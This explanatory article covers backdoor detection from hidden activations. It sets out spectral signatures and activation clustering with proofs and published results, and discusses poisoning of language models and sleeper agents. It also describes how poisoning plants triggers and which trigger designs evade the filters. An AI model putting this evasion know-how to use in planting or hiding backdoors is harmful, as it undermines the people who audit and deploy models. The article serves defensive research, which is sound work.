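# Detecting backdoors from hidden activations: spectral signatures, activation clustering and their use on language models

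## Poisoned training data and what hidden activations record

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works normally. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding or altering a small number of training examples, known as poisoned examples. A model trained on this data then learns the backdoor. Two groups showed that a defender could often find the poisoned examples from the trained network's hidden activations, the numbers it computes internally. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a direction in which the activations vary unusually. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for a separate cluster among them.

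### A stop sign with a sticker

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example. It used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a network that sorted signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The researchers pasted a small picture, about the size of a Post-it note, onto images of stop signs. The picture was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, depending on the version of the attack. They labelled these images as speed limits and trained the network on them together with the unaltered images. The network then classified between 90 and 94 percent of stop signs with stickers as speed limits. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95 percent confidence. Here the sticker is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target class, the class that the backdoored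 network assigns to inputs with the trigger.

Ordinary testing does not catch this, because developers test a classifier on examples held back from training, and those contain no stickers. Only the attacker knows that stickers matter. On clean signs, the three backdoored networks averaged 87.1 to 90.2 percent accuracy, compared with 90.0 percent for a network trained without a backdoor. The bomb version recognised only 76.3 percent of ordinary speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3 percent for the clean network. But a user would need the clean network to notice this difference, and would then have little reason to deploy the backdoored one.

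In that experiment the attacker trained the network and could change anything about the process. Both 2018 papers assume a weaker attacker, who can tamper with the data but not the training, and show that this is enough to plant a backdoor. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. With 250 poisoned images, their networks classified around 90 percent of triggered test images as the target class and kept the normal accuracy of 92 to 93 percent. Those 250 images are about 5 percent of the target class but about 0.5 percent of the whole training set. A published "poison rate" can be either figure. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines both.

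For language models, the poisoned share can be far smaller. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text, so someone reading a sample of it is very unlikely to find them.

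### Activations

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \phi(W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_0$ is the input, and training sets the weights $W_i$ and constants $b_i$. The vector $a_i$ contains layer $i$'s activations, one number per neuron, and is also called the layer's hidden representation. Every input produces one such vector at each layer. The small digit classifier that Gu and colleagues used has 512 neurons in its last hidden layer; other networks have thousands.

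Detection usually starts from the last hidden layer because the classifier computes its output from that layer alone. If a sticker makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, that layer must reflect the sticker's effect. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign networks that were active only when the sticker was in the image. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, most of which have nothing to do with the attack. On handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues detected more of the poisoned data when they used only the last hidden layer than when they included earlier ones. Using the last layer is still a rule of thumb. Tran and colleagues had success with many of the later layers and chose one slightly before the end, where their method removed the most poisoned images on average.

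Chen and colleagues give the intuition behind both methods. The network assigns a clean speed-limit sign to its class because of the features that speed-limit signs have. It assigns a stickered stop sign to the same class because of the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Because the network computes the same answer in different ways, the activations should differ too. This isn't guaranteed, since the output layer could give both groups the same class even if their activations coincided. Both 2018 methods depend on the assumption that the activations of poisoned and clean examples of a class are separate, which researchers call latent separability.

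### Means, directions and clusters

Suppose the last hidden layer had only two neurons, so that each training example could be plotted as a point on a plane. Of the 1,000 examples labelled "speed limit", 950 are clean and form a round cloud centred on the origin, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The other 50 are poisoned and form a cloud of the same shape, centred six units to the right.

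The mean is the average position of all 1,000 points. It lies 0.3 units to the right of the clean centre, since the poisoned points pull it only a little. The covariance matrix describes how the points spread around the mean $\mu$:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

For any vector $v$ of length 1, $v^\top \Sigma v$ is the variance of the points along $v$, and the top direction is the $v$ with the largest variance. On the sheet, the vertical variance is 1 and the horizontal variance is $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 6^2 = 2.71$, because the gap between the two clouds adds to the scatter within them. The top direction is therefore horizontal and runs from the clean points to the poisoned ones. The clean points centre on −0.3 and the poisoned points on 5.7, measured from the mean along this direction, so a simple cut-off separates them almost perfectly without anyone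 having to know which points were poisoned.

The example breaks easily, for instance if we stretch both clouds vertically until their standard deviation in that direction is 3. The vertical variance is then 9, so the top direction becomes vertical, and the clean and poisoned points have the same average position along it. The top direction follows the largest variation in the data, whether or not an attacker caused it.

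A person would still see two strips with a gap between them on the stretched sheet. These strips are clusters, groups whose members lie closer to one another than to the rest. A clustering algorithm looks for such groups using only distances, without labels. An algorithm set to return two groups will split even a single round cloud of points, so the defender still has to judge whether the split is meaningful.

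Hidden activations can separate poisoned examples from clean ones. When Chen and colleagues plotted the activations of several poisoned classes in three dimensions, each class formed two distinct clusters, while an unpoisoned class of film reviews did not. Tran and colleagues plotted 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images along the direction of greatest variance. The two groups overlapped when they used raw pixels but separated when they used activations.

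### Three detection tasks

"Backdoor detection" can mean any of three tasks, and they differ in what the defender has to work with.

Both 2018 methods search a training set for poisoned examples. The defender has the whole dataset with its labels, and can train a network on it and read the activations. The defender doesn't know the trigger, but it appears many times in the data, and the defender can compare thousands of examples with one another. The methods produce a list of examples to delete before retraining. Guo and colleagues point out that only someone who controls the training can do this, which rules out a customer who buys a finished model.

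Run-time detection checks the inputs to a model already in use. The defender has the model, perhaps some clean inputs, and one new input, and must decide whether that input contains a trigger. The defender may have no other triggered input to compare it with and, in a self-driving car, has little time. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of STRIP, a 2019 method that strongly disturbs the input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it tends to when a trigger determines the answer. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) treats this task as a mathematical game in which the attacker alters a function at a trigger and the defender tries to recognise the trigger when it appears. The defender has a chance only because the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger.

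The remaining task is to determine whether a finished model has a backdoor at all. The defender has the model's files and possibly a few clean inputs, but neither the training data nor any input with the trigger. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, focused its TrojAI programme mainly on this problem because organisations often take models from vendors or public repositories and never see the data. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), searching for poisoned data was outside the programme's initial scope. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, presents a scanner that works under the same restriction and looks for sleeper agents, which are language models that someone has deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears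 and then to misbehave.

The term "data level" has different meanings in different papers. Guo and colleagues use it for defences that inspect inputs at run time, while Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use it for defences that filter the training set, including the two 2018 methods. A good result on one task is also weak evidence of performance on the others. For example, a method that perfectly separates poisoned from clean training examples cannot help someone who has only the model.

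### From classifiers to language models

A classifier picks one answer from a short list, while a language model emits a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each picked from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000 entries. The model also computes an activation vector for every token at every layer. A text of 200 tokens in a model with 32 layers gives 6,400 vectors, and the defender has to decide which of them, or what average of them, should represent the example. A harder problem is that the 2018 methods sort the training examples by class and then look for two groups within each class, but fine-tuning data often consists of questions with free-form answers and has no classes. The planted behaviour can also be a small part of the output. In the experiments in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues,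 2024), the poisoned answers were the correct answers with an invitation to click on a malicious link at the end. Triggers also vary more than stickers do. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists rare words such as "cf", whole sentences, grammatical patterns and a mock-Elizabethan style. Wu and colleagues note that defences that read a classifier's scores for a handful of classes do not apply to generative language models. In TrojAI, detection techniques that worked on images often failed on language.

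### Measures of detection

Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when few examples are poisoned. If 1 percent are poisoned, a detector that flags nothing is 99 percent accurate. Chen and colleagues tested detection on handwritten digits with 10 percent of each class poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels gave an accuracy of 58.6 percent but an F1 of only 15.8 percent, while clustering the activations brought both figures close to 100 percent.

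An F1 score doesn't show whether a detector's errors are mostly missed poison or discarded clean data. Zhao and colleagues compared two earlier filters on a question-answering dataset with rare-word triggers. CUBE had a recall of 100 percent but an F1 of 52 percent, which implies a precision of about 35 percent, so it discarded nearly two clean examples for each poisoned one. GraCeFul had an F1 of 94 percent but missed 11 percent of the poisoned examples. Which error matters more depends on how much clean data the defender can spare and how few poisoned examples are enough for the attack to work.

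Many detectors give each example a score, and AUROC measures how well they do without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The cases can be training examples, run-time inputs or whole models, depending on the task. A high AUROC does not ensure usable precision. If 100 of 100,000 training examples are poisoned, and a detector at some cut-off catches all 100 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, its AUROC is at least 0.99. Yet about ten of every eleven examples it flags at that cut-off are clean.

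Attack success rate measures how well the backdoor works, not how well the detector does. For a classifier, it is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. For generated text, researchers have to define success. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, and measured the share of triggered outputs that switched. Researchers often report attack success rate with and without a filter, and it need not follow recall closely. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the rate was 85 percent without any filter and 0 percent after GraCeFul, although the training data still contained the poisoned examples that GraCeFul missed.

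## Spectral signatures (2018)

Tran and colleagues based their filter on the top direction of each class, along which poisoned examples can lie far from clean ones. They took the mathematics from robust statistics, which studies how to estimate means and variances when an adversary has corrupted part of the data. They called the mark that poisoned examples leave in the covariance matrix a spectral signature, because a matrix's set of eigenvalues is called its spectrum.

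### The algorithm

The defender starts with a labelled training set, an untrained network and a guess $k$ at the largest number of poisoned examples. The steps are:

1. Train the network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take the $n$ examples with one label, run them through the trained network and record their activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ at a late layer.
3. Subtract the mean $\bar{a}$ from each, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$.
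4. Compute the top right singular vector $v$ of $M$, which is the top direction of this class.
5. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((a_i - \bar{a}) \cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Delete the $1.5k$ examples with the highest scores.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from random starting weights on the examples that remain.

The network from step 1 has the backdoor, so the defender discards it after reading its activations. The score is squared because $v$ and $-v$ are equally valid singular vectors, so the poisoned examples may fall on either side of the mean. The factor of 1.5 makes the list longer because some clean examples also score highly and would otherwise displace poisoned ones.

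Step 6 deletes a fixed number of examples from every class, poisoned or not. With $k = 500$ on CIFAR-10, the filter deletes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in all. If an attacker has added 500 images to one class and the filter deletes all of them, its precision is 67 percent in that class but less than 7 percent over the whole dataset. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, tested the filter on unpoisoned datasets. It deleted 15 percent of CIFAR-10, and the accuracy of the retrained network fell from 94.1 to 91.3 percent. On a dataset of German traffic signs, it deleted 39 percent of the images.

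A defender who knew the target class could filter only that class, but according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), defenders usually know neither the target class nor the poison rate. Comparing scores between classes doesn't easily identify the target, because each class has its own scale. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) applies the same squared projection to medical images and replaces each score with its percentile rank within the class to put the classes on a common scale. Every class, including the clean ones, then has a top 10 percent, so the ranks alone can't identify the target class. The method combines the ranks with a clustering test.

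### How poison changes the covariance

Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of one class. The clean examples have mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, the poisoned examples have mean $\mu_p$ and covariance $\Sigma_p$, and the offset between the groups is $\Delta = \mu_p - \mu_c$. The mean of the whole class is $\mu_c + \varepsilon\Delta$. Measured from there, the clean examples centre on $-\varepsilon\Delta$ and the poisoned examples on $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$. Each group contributes its own covariance and a term for its distance from the overall mean, in proportion to its share:

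$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\left(\Sigma_c + \varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^\top\right) + \varepsilon\left(\Sigma_p + (1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^\top\right)$$

The two terms in $\Delta\Delta^\top$ add up to something simple, since $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$:

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_c + \varepsilon\Sigma_p + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

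Along a unit vector $u$, the last term adds variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(u \cdot \Delta)^2$. This is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ when $u$ points along the offset $\Delta$, and zero when $u$ is perpendicular to it. The offset therefore stretches the cloud in a single direction, and if the stretch is large enough, the top direction $v$ turns towards $\Delta$.

Tran and colleagues proved a lemma on how large an offset is enough. Let $\sigma^2$ be an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction, and let $\varepsilon$ be less than one half. If

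$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some cut-off $t$ along $v$ separates the groups. Less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples lie further than $t$ from the overall mean, and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples lie closer than $t$.

The proof first shows that $v$ leans towards the offset. No direction has more variance than $v$, so the variance along $v$ is at least the variance along $\Delta$, which is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. By the formula for $\Sigma$, the variance along $v$ is also at most $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(v \cdot \Delta)^2$. Together with the lemma's condition, these bounds give

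$$(v \cdot \Delta)^2 \;\ge\; \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} \;\ge\; \frac{2}{3}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{4\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The means of the two groups are therefore at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart along $v$. Chebyshev's inequality states that at most a fraction $1/c^2$ of any distribution lies more than $c$ standard deviations from its mean. With $c = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from that group's mean. When $\varepsilon$ is small, a cut-off about halfway between the means therefore puts at most roughly a fraction $\varepsilon$ of either group on the wrong side.

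The required offset grows quickly as the poison becomes rarer:

| Poisoned share of the class | Poisoned examples among 5,000 | Offset that satisfies the lemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 7.7σ |
| 0.01 | 50 | 24.5σ |
| 0.001 | 5 | 77.5σ |

At the 0.00016 percent that was enough to poison a large language model, it would be about 1,900σ.

These offsets are sufficient but not necessary. The lemma requires large offsets because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for distributions of any shape, including ones with far more extreme values than a bell curve. The two round clouds in the earlier example are six standard deviations apart and separate almost perfectly, although the lemma would require an offset of 11.

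The guarantee also permits more mistakes than the word "separates" suggests. In a class of 1,000 examples with 100 poisoned, up to 90 clean examples could lie beyond the cut-off, so the 150 examples the filter deletes could include as few as 60 of the poisoned ones.

The lemma describes ideal distributions, but a defender has only a finite sample. Tran and colleagues gave a second version for samples, which requires on the order of $d \log n / \varepsilon$ examples, where $d$ is the number of activations per example. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, reran the filter on CIFAR-10 with 4,096 activations per image. For a class of 5,500 images, 500 of them poisoned, the formula gives nearly 400,000 examples, before multiplying by a constant that the proof doesn't specify. The theory explains why the filter can work, but it doesn't guarantee the results on CIFAR-10.

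### When natural variation is larger

Suppose that the clean activations have a variance of 4 in one direction, perhaps because some photographs have dark backgrounds and others light ones, and a variance of 1 in every other direction. A tenth of the class is poisoned. The poisoned examples have the same spread as the clean ones, but their mean is offset at right angles to the natural direction. The variance along the offset is then

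$$1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times \lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

With an offset of 5, this is 3.25, which is less than 4, so the top direction is still the natural one. Clean and poisoned examples have the same distribution along that direction. The filter deletes 15 percent of the class, including about 15 percent of the poisoned examples, so a tenth of the remaining examples are still poisoned.

With an offset of 6, the variance along the offset is 4.24, and the offset becomes the top direction. The poisoned examples centre 5.4 units from the overall mean and the clean ones 0.6 units from it on the other side, each with a standard deviation of 1. If both groups are normally distributed, deleting the same 15 percent removes 99.9 percent of the poisoned examples.

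The switch happens at an offset of about 5.8. In a real sample it is less abrupt, because chance variation mixes two directions whose variances are close. The clouds that the filter misses are five standard deviations apart and would be easy to separate if the right direction were known. The lemma doesn't apply to either case, because $\sigma^2$ must bound the variance along the natural direction, which is 4, and the lemma then requires an offset of at least 15.5.

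Filtering along the wrong direction can increase the share of poisoned examples. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case where the clean variance is so large that the top direction is nearly perpendicular to the offset. The poisoned examples then project close to the centre of the clean ones, and the filter deletes clean examples from both ends.

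Hayase and colleagues observed the same thing on CIFAR-10. They added a one-pixel trigger to 125 truck images and labelled them as deer. The filter deleted nearly 190 images from the deer class, none of them poisoned. After retraining, attack success was 83 percent, compared with 63 percent without the filter. They found that the direction separating poisoned from clean images was often one in which real activations vary little, so they whitened the data, rescaling it to make natural variation equal in every direction.

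### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet, a standard type of image network, on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they picked a source class and a target class, such as cars and cats, and a small mark, which was one pixel, an X or an L. They chose four pairs of classes by hand and four at random. They added 250 or 500 marked images from the source class to the 5,000 clean images of the target class, which they describe as 5 and 10 percent poison. They measured attack success on 1,000 marked test images from the source class.

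In one of these attacks, adding aeroplanes with a grey pixel to the bird class raised the top singular value of the centred activations from 1,194 to 1,613. In another, adding cars with a brown pixel to the cat class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. The original values hardly changed, but each moved down a place. For birds, the two largest values were 1,194 and 1,116 before poisoning, and the second and third largest were 1,207 and 1,130 afterwards. This is what one would expect if the poison added one new direction with more variance than any natural one.

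The published figures imply that the offset between the clean and poisoned means was about half what the lemma requires at this poison share, but the scores of the two groups still separated clearly. Adding the aeroplanes moved the mean of the bird class by 6.2. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the mean moves by one eleventh of the offset, so the offset was about 68. For the clean birds, the squared singular value divided by the number of images gives a variance of 285, or a standard deviation of 16.9. The offset was therefore about four standard deviations.

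These are some of the results before and after filtering. The last column gives the share of marked images that a network trained on clean data assigns to the target class anyway:

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
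| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat (another trigger) | 250 | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The filter removed every poisoned image in 20 of the full set of 36 runs, which tested 18 triggers at two poison rates. After retraining, attack success was never more than 1.5 percentage points above the clean network's rate, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92 to 93 percent. Results were similar with VGG, another type of image network, where the filter missed at most 23 of 500 poisoned images.

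A filter can miss some of the poisoned images and still stop the attack. In the weakest case, the bird class with 250 poisoned images, the filter missed 57, nearly a quarter. Attack success still fell from 74.2 to 2.0 percent, because 57 images were too few to plant the backdoor again. Hayase and colleagues found a similar threshold for their one-pixel trigger. Without a filter, the trigger worked on 33 percent of test images with 62 poisoned images and on 7.5 percent with 31.

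The same case suggests that the signature is weaker when the network has not learned the backdoor well. With 500 images, the same trigger reached 89.8 percent success and the filter missed only 7. Tran and colleagues reported similar results with other random triggers, but only for runs in which the attack reached about 90 percent success, which leaves out the weakly learned backdoors. A NeurIPS reviewer noticed that the paper describes 250 images as enough for a successful attack but later says they were not enough for the two triggers it uses as illustrations.

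The reviewers also asked about classes that contain natural groups, such as mammals, which include bears, dogs and cats. In the published paper, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of pets. In all eight runs, the filter removed every marked car that they had labelled as a pet. When they labelled marked pets as cars, it missed at most six images. After retraining, attack success was 0.3 percent or less in both cases.

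This result is reassuring, but the test was not very demanding. One reviewer objected that a class with many breeds of dog varies a lot without falling into separate groups, and asked for data with strongly distinct groups or harmless outliers. Merging the labels also changes what the network learns, since the training objective no longer requires it to separate cats from dogs in its late layers.

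### Why a direction is necessary

Tran and colleagues found that two simpler statistics did not separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. These were the length of the activation vector, on which the two groups overlapped heavily, and the projection of the activations onto a random direction.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there are 4,096 activations, each with a variance of 1, and the poisoned group is offset by six units in one direction. The squared distance of a clean example from the clean mean is about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90 if the activations are independent and normally distributed. The offset increases the squared distance by only 36 on average, less than half a standard deviation. A random direction is nearly at right angles to the offset, so the group means typically differ along it by only about a sixty-fourth of the offset, or 0.1 units.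 Along the direction of the offset, they differ by six standard deviations.

The researchers also ran the filter directly on the images. They turned off the random shifts and flips usually used in training so that the trigger stayed in one place, but the filter still failed. Its success depends on how the network transforms the trigger between the pixels and the late layers.

### Amplification of the trigger

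Tran and colleagues attribute this to how classifiers learn. A car with one brown pixel and the label "cat" looks like a car in every other respect. Training can reduce the error on such images only by giving the pixel more weight than the wheels, windows and outline. Marked images in the training data almost always have the target label, so the pixel is a reliable clue and its effect grows over successive layers, while detail that does not help predict the label tends to fade. As a result, changing one pixel in about a thousand moves the activations by several standard deviations. Large networks have enough spare capacity to learn this extra rule without losing accuracy on ordinary images.

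On this account, a trigger has to influence the late layers strongly to change the answer, and the filter is designed to detect such strong influence. Tran and colleagues saw this as a barrier to designing undetectable attacks.

The contrast between pixels and activations supports the explanation, but no experiment in the paper isolates the cause. One reviewer asked whether the signature would persist in a network with fewer filters, or in a much smaller network trained to imitate the original. Tran and colleagues tested two types of network but did not vary the size of either.

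A network can learn a backdoor that the spectral filter mostly misses. A trigger changes the network's answer by moving the activations past the boundary between two classes. It shows up in the top direction only if it also produces more variance than any natural difference within the class, which the training objective doesn't require. Hayase and colleagues tested a trigger that adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image. With 500 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on 97.5 percent of triggered images, but the filter removed only 19 of the 500.

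The poisoned examples' activations also have to shift in the same direction. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the signature in federated learning, where many parties train a model together without pooling their data. It attributes the signature to a feature that all poisoned examples share. As a network learns the trigger, the activations of these examples become more similar to one another than to those of clean examples.

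An attacker can evade the filter by using several triggers. In another test, Hayase and colleagues put one pixel on half of the poisoned images and a different pixel on the other half, then used both pixels together at test time. The filter removed 172 of 500 poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 91 percent of the time after retraining. The two tests contradict the idea that spectral signatures are a general barrier to backdoor attacks. But both used attacks published after the 2018 paper, so they don't contradict any claim about the attacks known at the time.

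### "All known backdoor attacks"

Tran and colleagues describe the spectral signature as a property of all backdoor attacks known in 2018. However, they tested only triggers that were small marks, on a single dataset, and in later tests their filter missed some attacks from that period.

Qi and colleagues tested it against three attacks from 2017. The BadNets attack puts a small patch on the image, as in the stop-sign experiment. Blend mixes a faint second image into the whole picture. For Trojan, the attacker computes a trigger from the intermediate layers of a network. Qi and colleagues used the lowest poison rate at which each attack still worked well, which makes detection harder than at 5 or 10 percent of a class. The figures are averages over three runs:

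| Dataset | Attack | Recall of the filter | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 91.8% | 93.5% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trojan | 18.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Traffic signs | BadNets | 98.0% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs | Blend | 93.7% | 98.2% | 72.9% |
| Traffic signs | Trojan | 97.9% | 100% | 0.6% |

The Trojan attack on CIFAR-10 is a counterexample, at least at this poison rate. On traffic signs, the filter found almost all of the Trojan images, so the outcome does not depend on the type of trigger alone. The filter also found 94 percent of the poisoned images in the Blend attack on traffic signs, but the remaining few, unlike the 57 images in the bird class, were enough to keep the backdoor working on most triggered inputs.

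Even for the one-pixel triggers in the original experiments, how well the filter works depends on the classes and the number of poisoned images. With trucks labelled as deer, Hayase and colleagues found that the filter removed 471 poisoned images when there were 500, but only 103 when there were 250. In nine other pairs of classes, each with 500 poisoned images, it removed between 195 and 491. In three of those pairs, the attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time after retraining.

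More poison can make detection harder because the score measures distance from the overall mean. The added variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ is largest when half of the class is poisoned, so the top direction should then be easy to find. But the mean then lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so their examples get similar scores. If more than half of the class is poisoned, the clean examples are further from the mean and get the higher scores. The lemma therefore requires $\varepsilon$ to be less than one half.

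In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested the filter near this limit. They poisoned 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 5,000 images, which made up about half of the target class. The filter's recall was 16.8 percent for BadNets and 28.0 percent for Blend. Much of this shortfall arises because the filter removes a fixed number of images. The published error rates imply that it flagged only about 1,420 images each time, so its recall could not have exceeded 28.5 percent.

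Within that limit, the share of flagged images that were poisoned varied greatly between triggers. For Blend it was about 98 percent, so the filter did nearly as well as it could. For BadNets it was 59 percent, not much higher than the poisoned share of the class. For a later attack whose trigger is a smooth, low-frequency pattern, almost every flagged image was clean.

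## Activation clustering (2018)

Chen and colleagues published activation clustering in November 2018, the same month as spectral signatures. The method splits the examples in each class into two groups, then tests whether one of them is poison. Unlike the spectral filter, it can therefore leave clean classes unchanged, and it doesn't need an estimate of the poison rate to make the split.

### The algorithm

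The defender needs no data known to be clean. The steps are:

1. Train the network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group these vectors by class.
4. Within each class, reduce every vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis.
5. Split the class into two clusters with k-means.
6. Test whether either cluster is poison.
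7. Delete the poisoned clusters and retrain, or correct their labels and continue training.

For step 3, the paper's text groups examples by their dataset label, while its pseudocode groups them by the network's predicted class. The results are nearly the same if the network has learned its training data, including the poisoned examples.

Step 4 is there because k-means relies on distances, and with thousands of dimensions the nearest and furthest points lie at similar distances. Independent component analysis (ICA) treats the activations as a mixture of independent sources and tries to recover those sources. It usually whitens the data first, after which it only has to find a rotation, as *Tensor Methods in High Dimensional Data Analysis* (2024) explains. ICA looks for directions in which the data least resemble a bell curve, because mixtures of many sources tend towards a bell curve, according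 to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026). Along a direction that runs from a clean cluster to a poisoned one, the distribution of the data can have two humps, which makes that direction a good candidate. *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components* (2016) cites earlier work that found hidden clusters in a similar way.

Chen and colleagues found ICA more effective than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, but gave no figures. The difference probably comes from whitening, which rescales the directions to equal variance. Common ICA software keeps the ten directions of greatest variance, whitens them and then rotates them. Rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so k-means would produce the same clusters without it. Vicente, Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2007), in *Equivalence of Some Common Linear Feature Extraction Techniques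 for Appearance-Based Object Recognition*, also argued that whitened PCA can give the same results as ICA. Six and fourteen components worked about as well as ten.

K-means starts with two provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats this until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to make the scatter within the clusters as small as possible. He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, notes that for two clusters this is equivalent to maximising

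$$N_1 N_2 \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sizes of the clusters and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ their means. If the clusters are the clean and poisoned examples, dividing by $n^2$ gives $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, which is exactly the variance that the poison adds along the offset in the spectral analysis. For a given distance between the means, the product is largest when the clusters are equal in size. K-means therefore tends to produce clusters of similar size, as Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, also found in experiments.

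### Testing the clusters for poison

K-means returns two clusters for a clean class too, so Chen and colleagues proposed three tests. The one they recommend is exclusionary reclassification. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. Let $l$ be the number of examples that the new network assigns to their own label, and $p$ the number that it assigns to the most common other class. The cluster counts as poison if

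$$\frac{l}{p} < T$$

with a default threshold $T$ of 1. A network that has never seen stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits should classify most of them as stop signs. This also tells the defender which class the attacker took the images from.

The test requires training another network, and the defender has to remove the right cluster. If the defender removed the clean majority, only poisoned examples of that class would remain, so the new network would probably misclassify the clean ones and the test would flag them.

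Comparing the sizes of the two clusters takes much less computation. In the experiments, k-means put more than 99 percent of the poisoned examples in a different cluster from the clean ones, so the smaller cluster's share of the class was close to the poison rate. Clean classes split more evenly. A defender who believes at most 20 percent of any class is poisoned can flag every cluster that holds less than 20 percent of its class. This again requires an estimate of the poison rate, but only an upper limit.

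The remaining test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Sträng and Dinh (2025), in *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering*, give the definition. For example $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(i)$$

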